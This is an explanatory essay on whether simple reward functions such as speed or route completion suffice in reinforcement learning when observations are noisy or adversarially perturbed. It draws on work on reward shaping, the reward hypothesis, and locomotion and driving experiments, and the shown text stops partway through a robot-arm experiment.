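# Whether simple reward functions suffice for robust learning under perturbed observations

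## Rewards, observations and what it means for a reward to suffice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a simulated car, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns more of it. People choose how the reward is calculated, and the simplest rewards depend on one thing, such as a car's speed or the distance a walking robot covers. Many designers add terms for keeping to the lane or steering smoothly, hoping for quicker learning or better driving. Whether these terms are necessary depends partly on the task and partly on what the agent sees. Noisy sensors, camera blind spots and attackers who tamper with the readings can all make what it sees inaccurate or incomplete.

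### A car paid for its speed

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An example is a car that drives along a track and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The state s is the car's position, heading and speed, which are all that matters about the car for what happens next. The action a is a steering angle and a throttle setting. A transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number of metres the car gains along the track in that step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

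The policy π(a | s), usually a neural network, maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value function V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state.

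A reward for speed alone can favour careful driving. With γ = 0.99, a car that holds 20 metres per second earns 2 per step, for a return of 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. If it slides off the track after 50 steps and the episode ends there, its return is only about 79. A car that holds 15 metres per second and never crashes has a return of 150. The slower car does better, even though the reward has no term for crashing, because a crash loses all later reward. A "simple", or single-objective, reward is one like this, based on a single quantity with at most termination on failure and minor penalties added.

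### What the car sees

So far the car has acted on its true state, but a real car acts on sensor readings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The policy chooses an action based on the car's measured position, but the action takes effect at its true position. If the two differ, a route that looks clear may lead into a wall.

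The standard extension of the model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a probability for each observation given the true state. A single observation no longer identifies the state, so a good policy generally has to use the history of observations, or a belief (a probability for each possible state) computed from that history.

Four disturbances can affect what the agent observes. The most familiar is random noise, where each reading is the true value plus an error drawn from a fixed distribution. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty simulated tasks, offers Gaussian and bounded uniform errors as defaults. Another is missing information, where a reading may be exact but incomplete. A single camera frame shows where the car is, but not how fast it is going or what the road does beyond the next bend.

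An adversarial perturbation is a false observation that an adversary chooses to lower the agent's return. The adversary is limited, usually by a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change it may make to each component of the observation. Zhang and colleagues argue that a POMDP cannot describe this case because its observation probabilities do not express a worst case, so they define a separate state-adversarial model.

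The remaining disturbance corrupts the reward but not the observation. The car sees the track perfectly, but the device that computes its reward overestimates its speed. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) treats this as a separate problem. Agents normally use the reward only in training, so the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) sets reward errors aside when it considers robustness in use. A wrong observation can do damage in both training and use. One faulty sensor may also cause both reward and observation errors, if the training code computes the reward from the same reading that the policy receives.

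Timing matters for observation noise too. An agent that encounters the noise in training can learn to adjust to it, for instance by braking earlier because its position is uncertain, while an agent trained on clean readings has no reason to. But noise in training also makes the evidence the agent learns from less reliable. Gu and colleagues tested both arrangements on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 on the observed state. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise appeared only at test time.

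Perturbed observations are different from changed dynamics. If the track is wet or the car carries a heavier load, the transition function has changed, but the car may still read its own state perfectly. Much of the literature on "robust" reinforcement learning is about changed dynamics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) defines the field by uncertainty in the transition dynamics, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that many studies add uncertain physical parameters, such as mass or friction, to the transition function. Some experiments mix up the two problems. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work that trained agents with strong attacks but evaluated them mainly on changed environments. Good performance in a changed environment does not show that a policy can handle perturbed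 observations.

### Adding guidance without changing the task

A shaped reward for the car might be its speed, minus half its distance from the lane centre, minus a tenth of the change in steering angle. The weights determine how much speed is worth giving up to stay centred and steer smoothly. If the lane weight is large, the best policy no longer cuts corners, even where cutting them is the fastest way round, so the designer has changed the task, perhaps without intending to.

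In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a classic example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen also gives a version small enough to check by hand. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns +2 and a step back −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent can earn more by going back and forth enough times than by going to the goal.

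Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state a potential Φ(s), for example minus the distance to the finish, and train the agent on

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses that bonus when it moves back. In Klassen's small example, successive states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each step has a reward of −1 before shaping. With shaping, a step forward gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

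The general argument is short. Add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps, and each potential that enters as an arrival leaves again as a departure. Only the ends survive:

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

In an endless task, the first term on the right goes to zero if Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The optimal Q(s, a) also drops by Φ(s) for every action, so the best action doesn't change.

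Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee, apart from rescaling the original reward. The lane penalty above subtracts reward at every step and never gives it back, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The theorem concerns policies that observe the true state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, observe that the cancellation happens along every trajectory, whatever the policy observes, so the guarantee extends to agents that observe only part of the state. The same reasoning covers noisy observations, as long as the training code computes Φ from the true state.

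### Three senses of "suffices"

A reward can suffice in three increasingly demanding senses. The first is that it ranks the desired behaviour highest, so that the policy with the best return is the one the designer wanted. This depends on the task and the reward, not on how the agent learns. The reward hypothesis concerns whether one number per step can express every goal. The second sense is that an agent can learn the behaviour from that reward with a given algorithm and a finite amount of experience. The third is that the learned policy still performs well when its observations are wrong. The fair comparison is then with the best policy that the observations allow. A car that slows from 20 to 15 metres per second in fog loses return, but it may still be driving as well as possible given what it can observe.

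How well an agent learns depends on the algorithm as well as on how the reward ranks policies. Many experiments in this field use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a while and compares what followed each action with the prediction of a second network, the critic. It then makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. To keep one batch of experience from changing the policy too much, PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so that moving the ratio further in the favoured direction beyond a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 does not improve the training objective. The updates use single rewards and sums over short horizons rather than the return of whole episodes. Two rewards that rank all policies identically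 can therefore train very differently, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the speed of learning depends on the potential used to shape the reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with a PPO agent that has no memory. The agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening in a line of lava or, in an easier task, a wall. It sees a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. The basic reward is given only when the agent reaches the goal, and is larger the sooner it arrives. The other conditions add a potential based on straight-line distance, a potential based on the shortest open path, or a naive bonus that rewards getting closer without penalizing moving away. The table gives the average final success rate over ten runs, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets.

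| Training reward | Lava, 7 × 7 | Lava, 5 × 5 | Wall, 7 × 7 | Wall, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.76 (1) | 0.71 (2) | 1.00 (0) | 0.96 (0) |
| With straight-line potential | 0.61 (3) | 0.71 (1) | 0.97 (0) | 0.93 (0) |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.93 (0) | 0.89 (0) | 0.98 (0) | 0.68 (3) |
| With naive bonus | 0.00 (10) | not run | 0.00 (10) | not run |

The first three rows have almost the same ranking of policies, so the differences between them come from learning. On the lava task, the goal-only reward ranks the right behaviour highest, but some runs still never found it. The problem was exploration. In the wider-view runs that the two researchers examined, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential, which points through the gap, helped clearly with the small view and only just with the large one. But on the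 wall task with the small view, three of the ten runs with this potential got stuck in loops, while every goal-only run learned. That difference is not statistically significant, and the cause is still unknown.

Termination also rewarded stepping into lava with an immediate bonus, because the potential is zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else. The bonus cancels out over the whole episode, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. With the 7 × 7 view, 53% of early training episodes under the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% under the goal-only reward.

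The naive bonus fails differently because it may not rank reaching the goal above other behaviour. An agent can earn about 2.0 in discounted reward by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells, roughly as much as by reaching the goal.

A policy can also learn a task well and still fail when its observations are perturbed. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on clean observations in simulated walking tasks, then perturbed the trained policies' observations. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the average return was 4,620 with clean observations and 4,480 under random noise of limited size. The strongest attack within the same limit reduced it to 914. On Humanoid, a more complex body, the corresponding figures were 5,271, 5,648 and 884; the apparent gain under random noise is well within the spread between episodes. The reward was the same in all these tests. Both policies would have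 passed a test with random noise alone, so calling a reward sufficient in this last sense means little without stating the kind and size of the disturbance.

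## Can one number per step express the goal?

### Two hypotheses about reward

An agent can learn the right behaviour from a reward only if the reward ranks that behaviour above the alternatives. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that such a reward always exists. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Researchers call this number a scalar reward, whereas a vector reward has a separate number for each aim. The hypothesis doesn't limit how complicated the calculation of the scalar reward can be.

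*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) cautions against confusing its claim with Sutton's hypothesis, although Sutton was a coauthor. Sutton's hypothesis is that a reward exists for any given goal. The 2021 paper claims that, in a rich enough environment, an agent that maximizes almost any reward well will need perception, memory, planning and social skill. A squirrel that only minimizes hunger still has to find nuts, handle them in wind and snow, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to recognize utensils through clutter and glare. In the most extreme example, a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, drive vehicles or set up a pebble-collecting company. The evidence is more modest. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, received 0 until the last move and then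 +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it discovered new opening sequences without any reward for good openings.

If Silver and colleagues are right, a simple reward can also produce the ability to cope with poor observations. A robot that mistakes a dirty plate for a clean one loses reward, so it gains from learning to see through glare. But it has to encounter glare while it is learning, and it has to learn well. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this takes, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The pebble example also shows that a capable agent may not do what people want, since someone who asked for a few pebbles would probably not want a quarrying company.

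Some critics rejected the claim. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it was almost meaningless, and *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argued that maximizing reward does not explain knowledge, language or perception. These disputes are about the nature of intelligence. Sutton's hypothesis matters more to someone choosing a reward for a car, and it is easier to test, by writing down a goal precisely and then looking for a reward that expresses it.

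### A task with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, did this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies divides policies into good and bad.
- A policy ordering ranks some policies above others and may leave the rest unranked.
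- A trajectory ordering ranks sequences of states and actions, so it can cover a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer subgoal within twenty.

A reward expresses the task if the returns from the start state are consistent with the division or the ordering. For each definition, Abel and colleagues proved that some combination of environment and task has no such reward.

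One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. A car circles a track with two forks, A and B. It can go left or right at each fork, and both roads lead to the other fork. The designer wants it to go left at one fork and right at the other, but does not mind which fork gets which turn. The four deterministic policies are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the turn at fork A. LR and RL are acceptable.

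A Markov reward gives one number to each turn at each fork. Let a_L and a_R be the discounted totals from always turning left or right at A, and b_L and b_R the totals for B. Then V(LR) = a_L + b_R and V(RL) = a_R + b_L, while V(LL) = a_L + b_L and V(RR) = a_R + b_R. Adding these up gives

V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR).

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the task.

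Such tasks are not rare. For each setting they tested, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and Ho (2026) restate the theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. The original theorem is weaker, and has to be, because an environment with only one action has only one policy and so nothing to rank.

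If the state in the fork task includes the car's last turn, a reward of 1 for each turn that differs from the last one makes the car alternate. Reward machines, small automata that track the relevant part of the history, do this more systematically. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The machine's state records which metal the agent collected, so the reward is Markov again and standard algorithms work. Because ordinary reward machines output fixed numbers and cannot represent noisy rewards, the paper introduces a stochastic version.

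Another remedy is to use more than one number per step. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives (0, 0) for one action and (1, −1) for the other, and accepts a policy if its first discounted total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. For the car, this means the discounted number of right turns must be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is 0 for LL, 10 for RR, about 4.7 for LR and about 5.3 for RL, so only the two acceptable policies, LR and RL, pass.

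This works for a geometric reason. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A scalar reward with a pass mark divides the points with one flat cut. The four fork policies are the corners of a parallelogram, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners, so no single cut separates them from the other two, but two parallel cuts do. Miura proved that enough cuts will always separate acceptable from unacceptable deterministic policies, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy share the same point. However, the agent in this scheme has to satisfy limits rather than maximize anything, which makes the problem different from ordinary reinforcement learning.

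### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked in the other direction and asked what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to exist. Their preferences are over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

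- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already give each history a utility u, and the change in utility at each step can serve as a reward. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes it Markov. Put the same step t in front of two histories A and B. The condition then requires

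u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. A shared beginning can weaken a preference between two continuations, or remove it, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and they formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The fork task breaks the fifth condition because the turn taken at A reverses the designer's preference at B. The designer prefers a right turn at B after a left turn at A, and a left turn at B after a right turn at A.

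Abel and colleagues gave another counterexample, in which two policies choose the same action in the first state, and that action keeps the agent there forever. The policies differ only in what they would do in a second state, which the agent never reaches. In this task, one policy is acceptable and the other is not, but their returns are always equal. Bowling and colleagues reject this counterexample, arguing that the two policies produce identical histories, so preferring one is not a preference about outcomes.

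That seems right as long as the observations are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports the second state while the agent is still in the first, the two policies may act differently, and a designer has good reason to prefer one. A reward cannot separate them during training on accurate observations, because this situation never arises. To separate them, the training has to include the false reading, or at least the second state.

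*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that whether a goal has a reward depends on whether it meets the five conditions, but does not establish that every human goal meets them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts this conditional result and looks for a challenge to the reward hypothesis in the open-ended process of evolution. Two more ordinary kinds of goal, balancing several aims and avoiding risk, also cause problems.

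### Competing aims and risk

Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted sums leave out some reasonable compromises.

Suppose a car has three driving styles, scored for speed and comfort: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort, they score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight makes the balanced style win. This doesn't matter if only long-run averages count, because tossing a coin between the two extreme styles averages (5, 5), which is better than the balanced style. But it does matter if every passenger should have a tolerable ride, because each ride chosen by coin toss still scores 0 on either speed or comfort.

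Defenders of scalar reward point out that a weighted sum of ten aims is still one number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out judging a policy by its worst-served aim, giving safety strict priority over speed, and maximizing speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

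A goal that limits crashes can violate independence. Suppose that fast driving has an average return of 200 and crashes on 2% of trips, steady driving returns 150 without crashes, and crawling returns 100 without crashes. The designer wants the highest return with crashes on no more than 1% of trips, and so prefers steady driving to fast driving, which exceeds the limit. If crawling replaces half of the trips in each plan, the fast plan crashes on 1% of trips, which is allowed, and returns 150, while the steady plan returns 125. The designer now prefers the fast plan, so the preference has reversed. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reversal in a two-step problem.

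Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state, a Markov reward can always make it optimal by giving 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because learning in a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

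Risk gives a similar result. An agent that maximizes expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total, so that each further unit adds less. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can transform the return in this way. If two such rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

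Bowling and colleagues describe a small game that shows why. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer scores each plan by its average total minus more than twice its variance, the second plan is better. But the agent must remember the first reward to follow that plan, and a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that needs no such memory.

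Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the state includes. Silver and colleagues allow the environment, which produces the reward, to depend on the whole history. It could give zero reward until the end of a trip and then the logarithm of the total distance. This reward is scalar and cautious, but it falls outside Skalse and Abate's theorem because it is not Markov in the original state. Skalse and Abate's setting is more relevant in practice, since standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, and a designer who wants the cautious version has to add the running total to the state.

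The agent then has to know that total when it acts. Most agents can do without the reward once training ends, but this one needs it for as long as it is in use, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) notes. An error in measuring the reward then becomes an error in what the agent observes.

### A scalar can be anything but simple

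Even if a scalar reward could express every goal, speed might not be enough as the reward. A reward of 1 for each correct action is a scalar, but writing it down requires knowing the whole policy in advance. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that, in a known, finite environment, constructs a reward for any task that has one and otherwise determines that none exists. The reward may have a different number for every state and action. When they allowed only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem became NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

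One experiment compares the two kinds of reward directly. An agent crosses a small grid containing a goal and a fire, and 35% of its moves slip sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The constructed reward was designed to make two extremely cautious policies optimal. Under these policies, an agent beside the fire never steps towards the goal and instead waits for a slip to carry it past the fire. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) directly, quickly found one of these policies with the constructed reward. With the usual reward it settled slightly short of them, because that reward makes other policies optimal. Both rewards are scalars, but only the constructed one, which is more complicated, expresses this degree of caution.

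A reward that looks simple can also be a sum of several terms. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) point out in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the standard reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, combines forward speed, a bonus for not falling and a penalty for effort. Calling this reward single-objective is still reasonable if the designer gave the bonus and penalty small weights, but a large bonus for staying upright could make standing still the best policy.

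A reward for speed encourages anything that helps the car make progress, such as staying on the track, but it doesn't account for anything else, such as the passenger's comfort. Two equally fast policies earn the same reward even if one jolts the passenger more, and a slightly faster policy earns a higher reward no matter how much it jolts the passenger.

A reward for speed partly accounts for safety, because a crashed car earns no further reward. Suppose the car from the earlier example, with its return of 200, reaches a shortcut that would gain 3 extra metres at once but carries a 1% chance of a crash that ends the episode with no further reward. The expected return from the shortcut is 0.99 × 203 = 200.97, slightly more than from staying on the road, so the optimal policy takes it. A designer who thinks that too dangerous can add a large crash penalty of 100, half the original return,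 which lowers the shortcut's value to 199.97 and makes staying on the road optimal. The reward is still one number per step, but it now includes a judgement about safety that was missing from the reward for speed.

Simple rewards do have an advantage when the agent has to work in more than one environment. If a reward counts metres gained, a designer can use it unchanged on a new track. More elaborate goals may not carry over so easily. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "always be able to return to the start". In one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize them, but no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Abel and colleagues likewise found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

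None of these theorems addresses how easily an agent learns. Abel and colleagues state as an assumption that they ignore the reward's effect on the learning process. Abel and Ho compare a reward to the form of a sentence and the preferences it stands for to the sentence's meaning. In these terms, potential-based shaping changes the form but keeps the meaning. The lava-grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed how differently an agent can learn from rewards that stand for almost the same preferences.

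Sensor noise can change which policy is best without changing the goal that the reward defines. If errors in the measured position raise the risk of crashing on the shortcut from 1% to 2%, the shortcut is worth 0.98 × 203 = 198.94. That is less than the road is worth, so the best policy stays on the road, even though the reward has no added term for caution. An agent can learn this from the speed reward only if the noise is present in training.

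The expected return averages over this noise because the noise has fixed probabilities. A designer who wants good performance against an adversary wants to maximize the worst-case return instead, which usually means changing how the agent trains or adding robustness as a separate objective.

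## Learning from a reward for speed or progress alone

The best policy for a speed reward may drive carefully, but an agent has to find it by trial and error, starting from a policy that can hardly steer. The agent may get stuck before finding it. Most experiments on this problem take observations directly from a simulator, without sensor errors, so when learning fails, the cause is the reward, the task or the algorithm.

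### Running, jumping and crouching

Simulated walking was an early test. In 2017 researchers usually wrote detailed rewards for it, and slight changes to these rewards could produce unexpected gaits. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) kept the reward simple and varied the terrain instead.

They trained three bodies with a version of PPO that gathers experience from many simulations at once: a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a four-legged body and a humanoid. The four-legged body's reward at each step was

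r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²,

where v is the forward speed, n is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, and ‖u‖² grows with the torques at the joints. At one metre per second, speed earns 1 and an upright torso adds only 0.05. The walker's reward gave speed a weight of 10 and included a small penalty for holding the torso too high or too low above the feet. The humanoid's reward for speed usually stopped rising at 4 metres per second, and each step without a fall added 0.02. Heess and colleagues adapted these formulas from earlier work without careful tuning, and never changed a body's reward to bring out a particular behaviour.

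Every episode had a new course, with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, walls or overhead platforms. The agents could sense the terrain ahead. The walker, for example, received 50 measurements of the height of the ground, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. It learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The reward had no term for jumping, and crouching slightly reduced the walker's reward because it lowered the torso. But a walker stuck in front of a platform earns nothing for speed, so crouching to get past it earned more overall. The four-legged body learned which obstacles it could climb and which it had to walk around.

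Heess and colleagues also expected varied terrain to produce sturdier gaits. On flat ground, a clumsy gait may be almost as fast as a good one, so both earn nearly the same reward, while obstacles widen the difference. To test this, they compared policies trained on flat ground with policies trained on hurdles. They changed the friction, added rubble, altered actuator strength or tilted the ground, without giving the agents any reading of the change. The policies trained on hurdles tended to do better, sometimes clearly. However, the comparison used representative policies rather than averages over many training runs. It also tested changes in dynamics rather than sensor noise, as the agents' readings of their own joints stayed accurate.

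Training was less reliable for the humanoid. Runs with the same settings but different random seeds produced very different gaits. In some runs, it learned slowly or stopped improving early, while in others it did well but moved oddly, since a body with so many joints can move forward in many ways. The outcome also depended on the algorithm, the exploration method, the exact reward and the rule for ending an episode, for example when the head came too close to the ground. Heess and colleagues still obtained several good humanoid policies for each terrain, but they did not claim that varied terrain would be enough in general.

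### Driving for route completion

Early driving agents learned from a reward for speed, in episodes that ended on any infraction, but only on empty roads. Several research groups then reported that such rewards were not enough in city traffic, where a car also has to deal with other drivers, and designers added guidance.

Roach, a planner from 2021 for the driving simulator CARLA, is widely used. Its reward sums terms that measure how close the car's speed, position and orientation are to desired values. These values are computed from hand-written driving rules, so the agent receives detailed feedback at every step. But if the rules are poor, the reward favours poor driving.

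Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced this sum with

r = RC · ∏p − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. ∏p is the product of several factors, each equal to 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it does not. T is a penalty at the end of the episode, equal to 1 after a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise.

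Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second along a 1-kilometre route and makes ten decisions per second. Each step completes 0.1% of the route and earns 0.1. If the car is 4 kilometres per hour over the speed limit, one factor drops to 0.5, halving the step's reward to 0.05. If it is also within a second of hitting something, another factor of 0.5 halves the reward again to 0.025. Three more factors cover driving outside the permitted lanes, distance from the lane centre, and comfort. An episode ends if the car hits anything, leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from its route, or hardly moves for 90 seconds.

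This reward takes some work to program because it has five soft penalties and six reasons for termination. The lane-centre penalty can also be large, since its factor falls to zero at the lane marking. The reward is simple in the sense that a car can earn it only by making progress. Because the penalties multiply the progress term, a stationary car earns nothing, however well it obeys the rules, whereas a sum like Roach's can keep rewarding it for being in the right place and facing the right way.

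Jaeger and colleagues trained PPO with both rewards and tested the policies on 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, so 100 is perfect. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs. A mini-batch is the set of experience steps that PPO averages over in a single policy update.

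| Training reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed reward did better with the usual mini-batch of 256, which fits earlier reports that simple rewards fail in traffic. The simple reward did better when the mini-batch was larger, so testing only the usual setting would have made it look inadequate.

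The Roach policies trained with the larger mini-batch got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but worse than some very different one. On many routes the car did not drive, so it earned the rewards for position and orientation but gave up some of the reward for speed. To do better, it needed to learn to accelerate and steer together, because a car that accelerates without steering soon loses the other rewards. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but still could not steer.

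Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation between updates that might otherwise push a policy out of a local optimum. There may also be a simpler contributing cause. They enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates. If the total experience stayed the same, the policy received only about a quarter as many updates, so some of the Roach policies may have needed more training time. But policies trained with the simple reward improved under the same change, so a lack of updates can't be the whole explanation.

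Traffic lights created another local optimum, even at the usual mini-batch size. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at no risk. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some Roach agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Many eventually stopped doing this, but one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. A reward for route completion removes this incentive, because waiting earns nothing and the whole route is worth only 100 points.

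At their best settings, the route completion reward scored 38 and the Roach reward scored 34, a difference within the spread of the Roach runs. Changing PPO's settings mattered more. The Roach reward scored 22 with its designers' settings and 34 with a standard set developed for Atari games. The simple reward's larger advantage was that it kept working with big mini-batches, which let many simulators collect experience at the same time. With a mini-batch of 16,384 and 300 million steps of experience, the average score over three runs rose to 64. A comparable agent with 10 million steps scored 31.

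The score of 64 compares with 22 for the original Roach recipe, but the gap reflects thirty times as much data, different settings and a wider view of the road as well as the new reward. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, partly because it had information about which dangerous situations would occur.

The planner received a top-down map showing the true positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic and the true state of the lights, so none of this tests robustness to noise.

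### A reward for finishing sooner

The route-completion reward favours speed only through discounting. Fast and slow cars both collect 100 points if they finish without infractions. On the 1-kilometre route, a car at 10 metres per second earns 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 10. At half the speed, it earns half as much per step, and its return is about 5.

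A designer can also base the reward on time alone. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, gave robots a reward of −1 at every step until they reached a goal. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps taken, so the best policy reaches the goal as soon as possible.

This minimum-time reward needs a different rule for failure. If a crash ended the episode, a car that crashed after 5 steps would have a return of −5, while one that finished a lap in 300 steps would have −300. Vasan and colleagues avoided this by ending the episode only at the goal. If the robot runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the step count continues. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 for each reset, a robot that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return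 of −385.

One experiment compared three rewards on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The guiding reward was 1 when the fingertip was inside the target and minus its distance to the target otherwise. The contact reward was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The third was the minimum-time reward. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic, which estimates Q(s, a) from stored experience. Each reward had 30 training runs.

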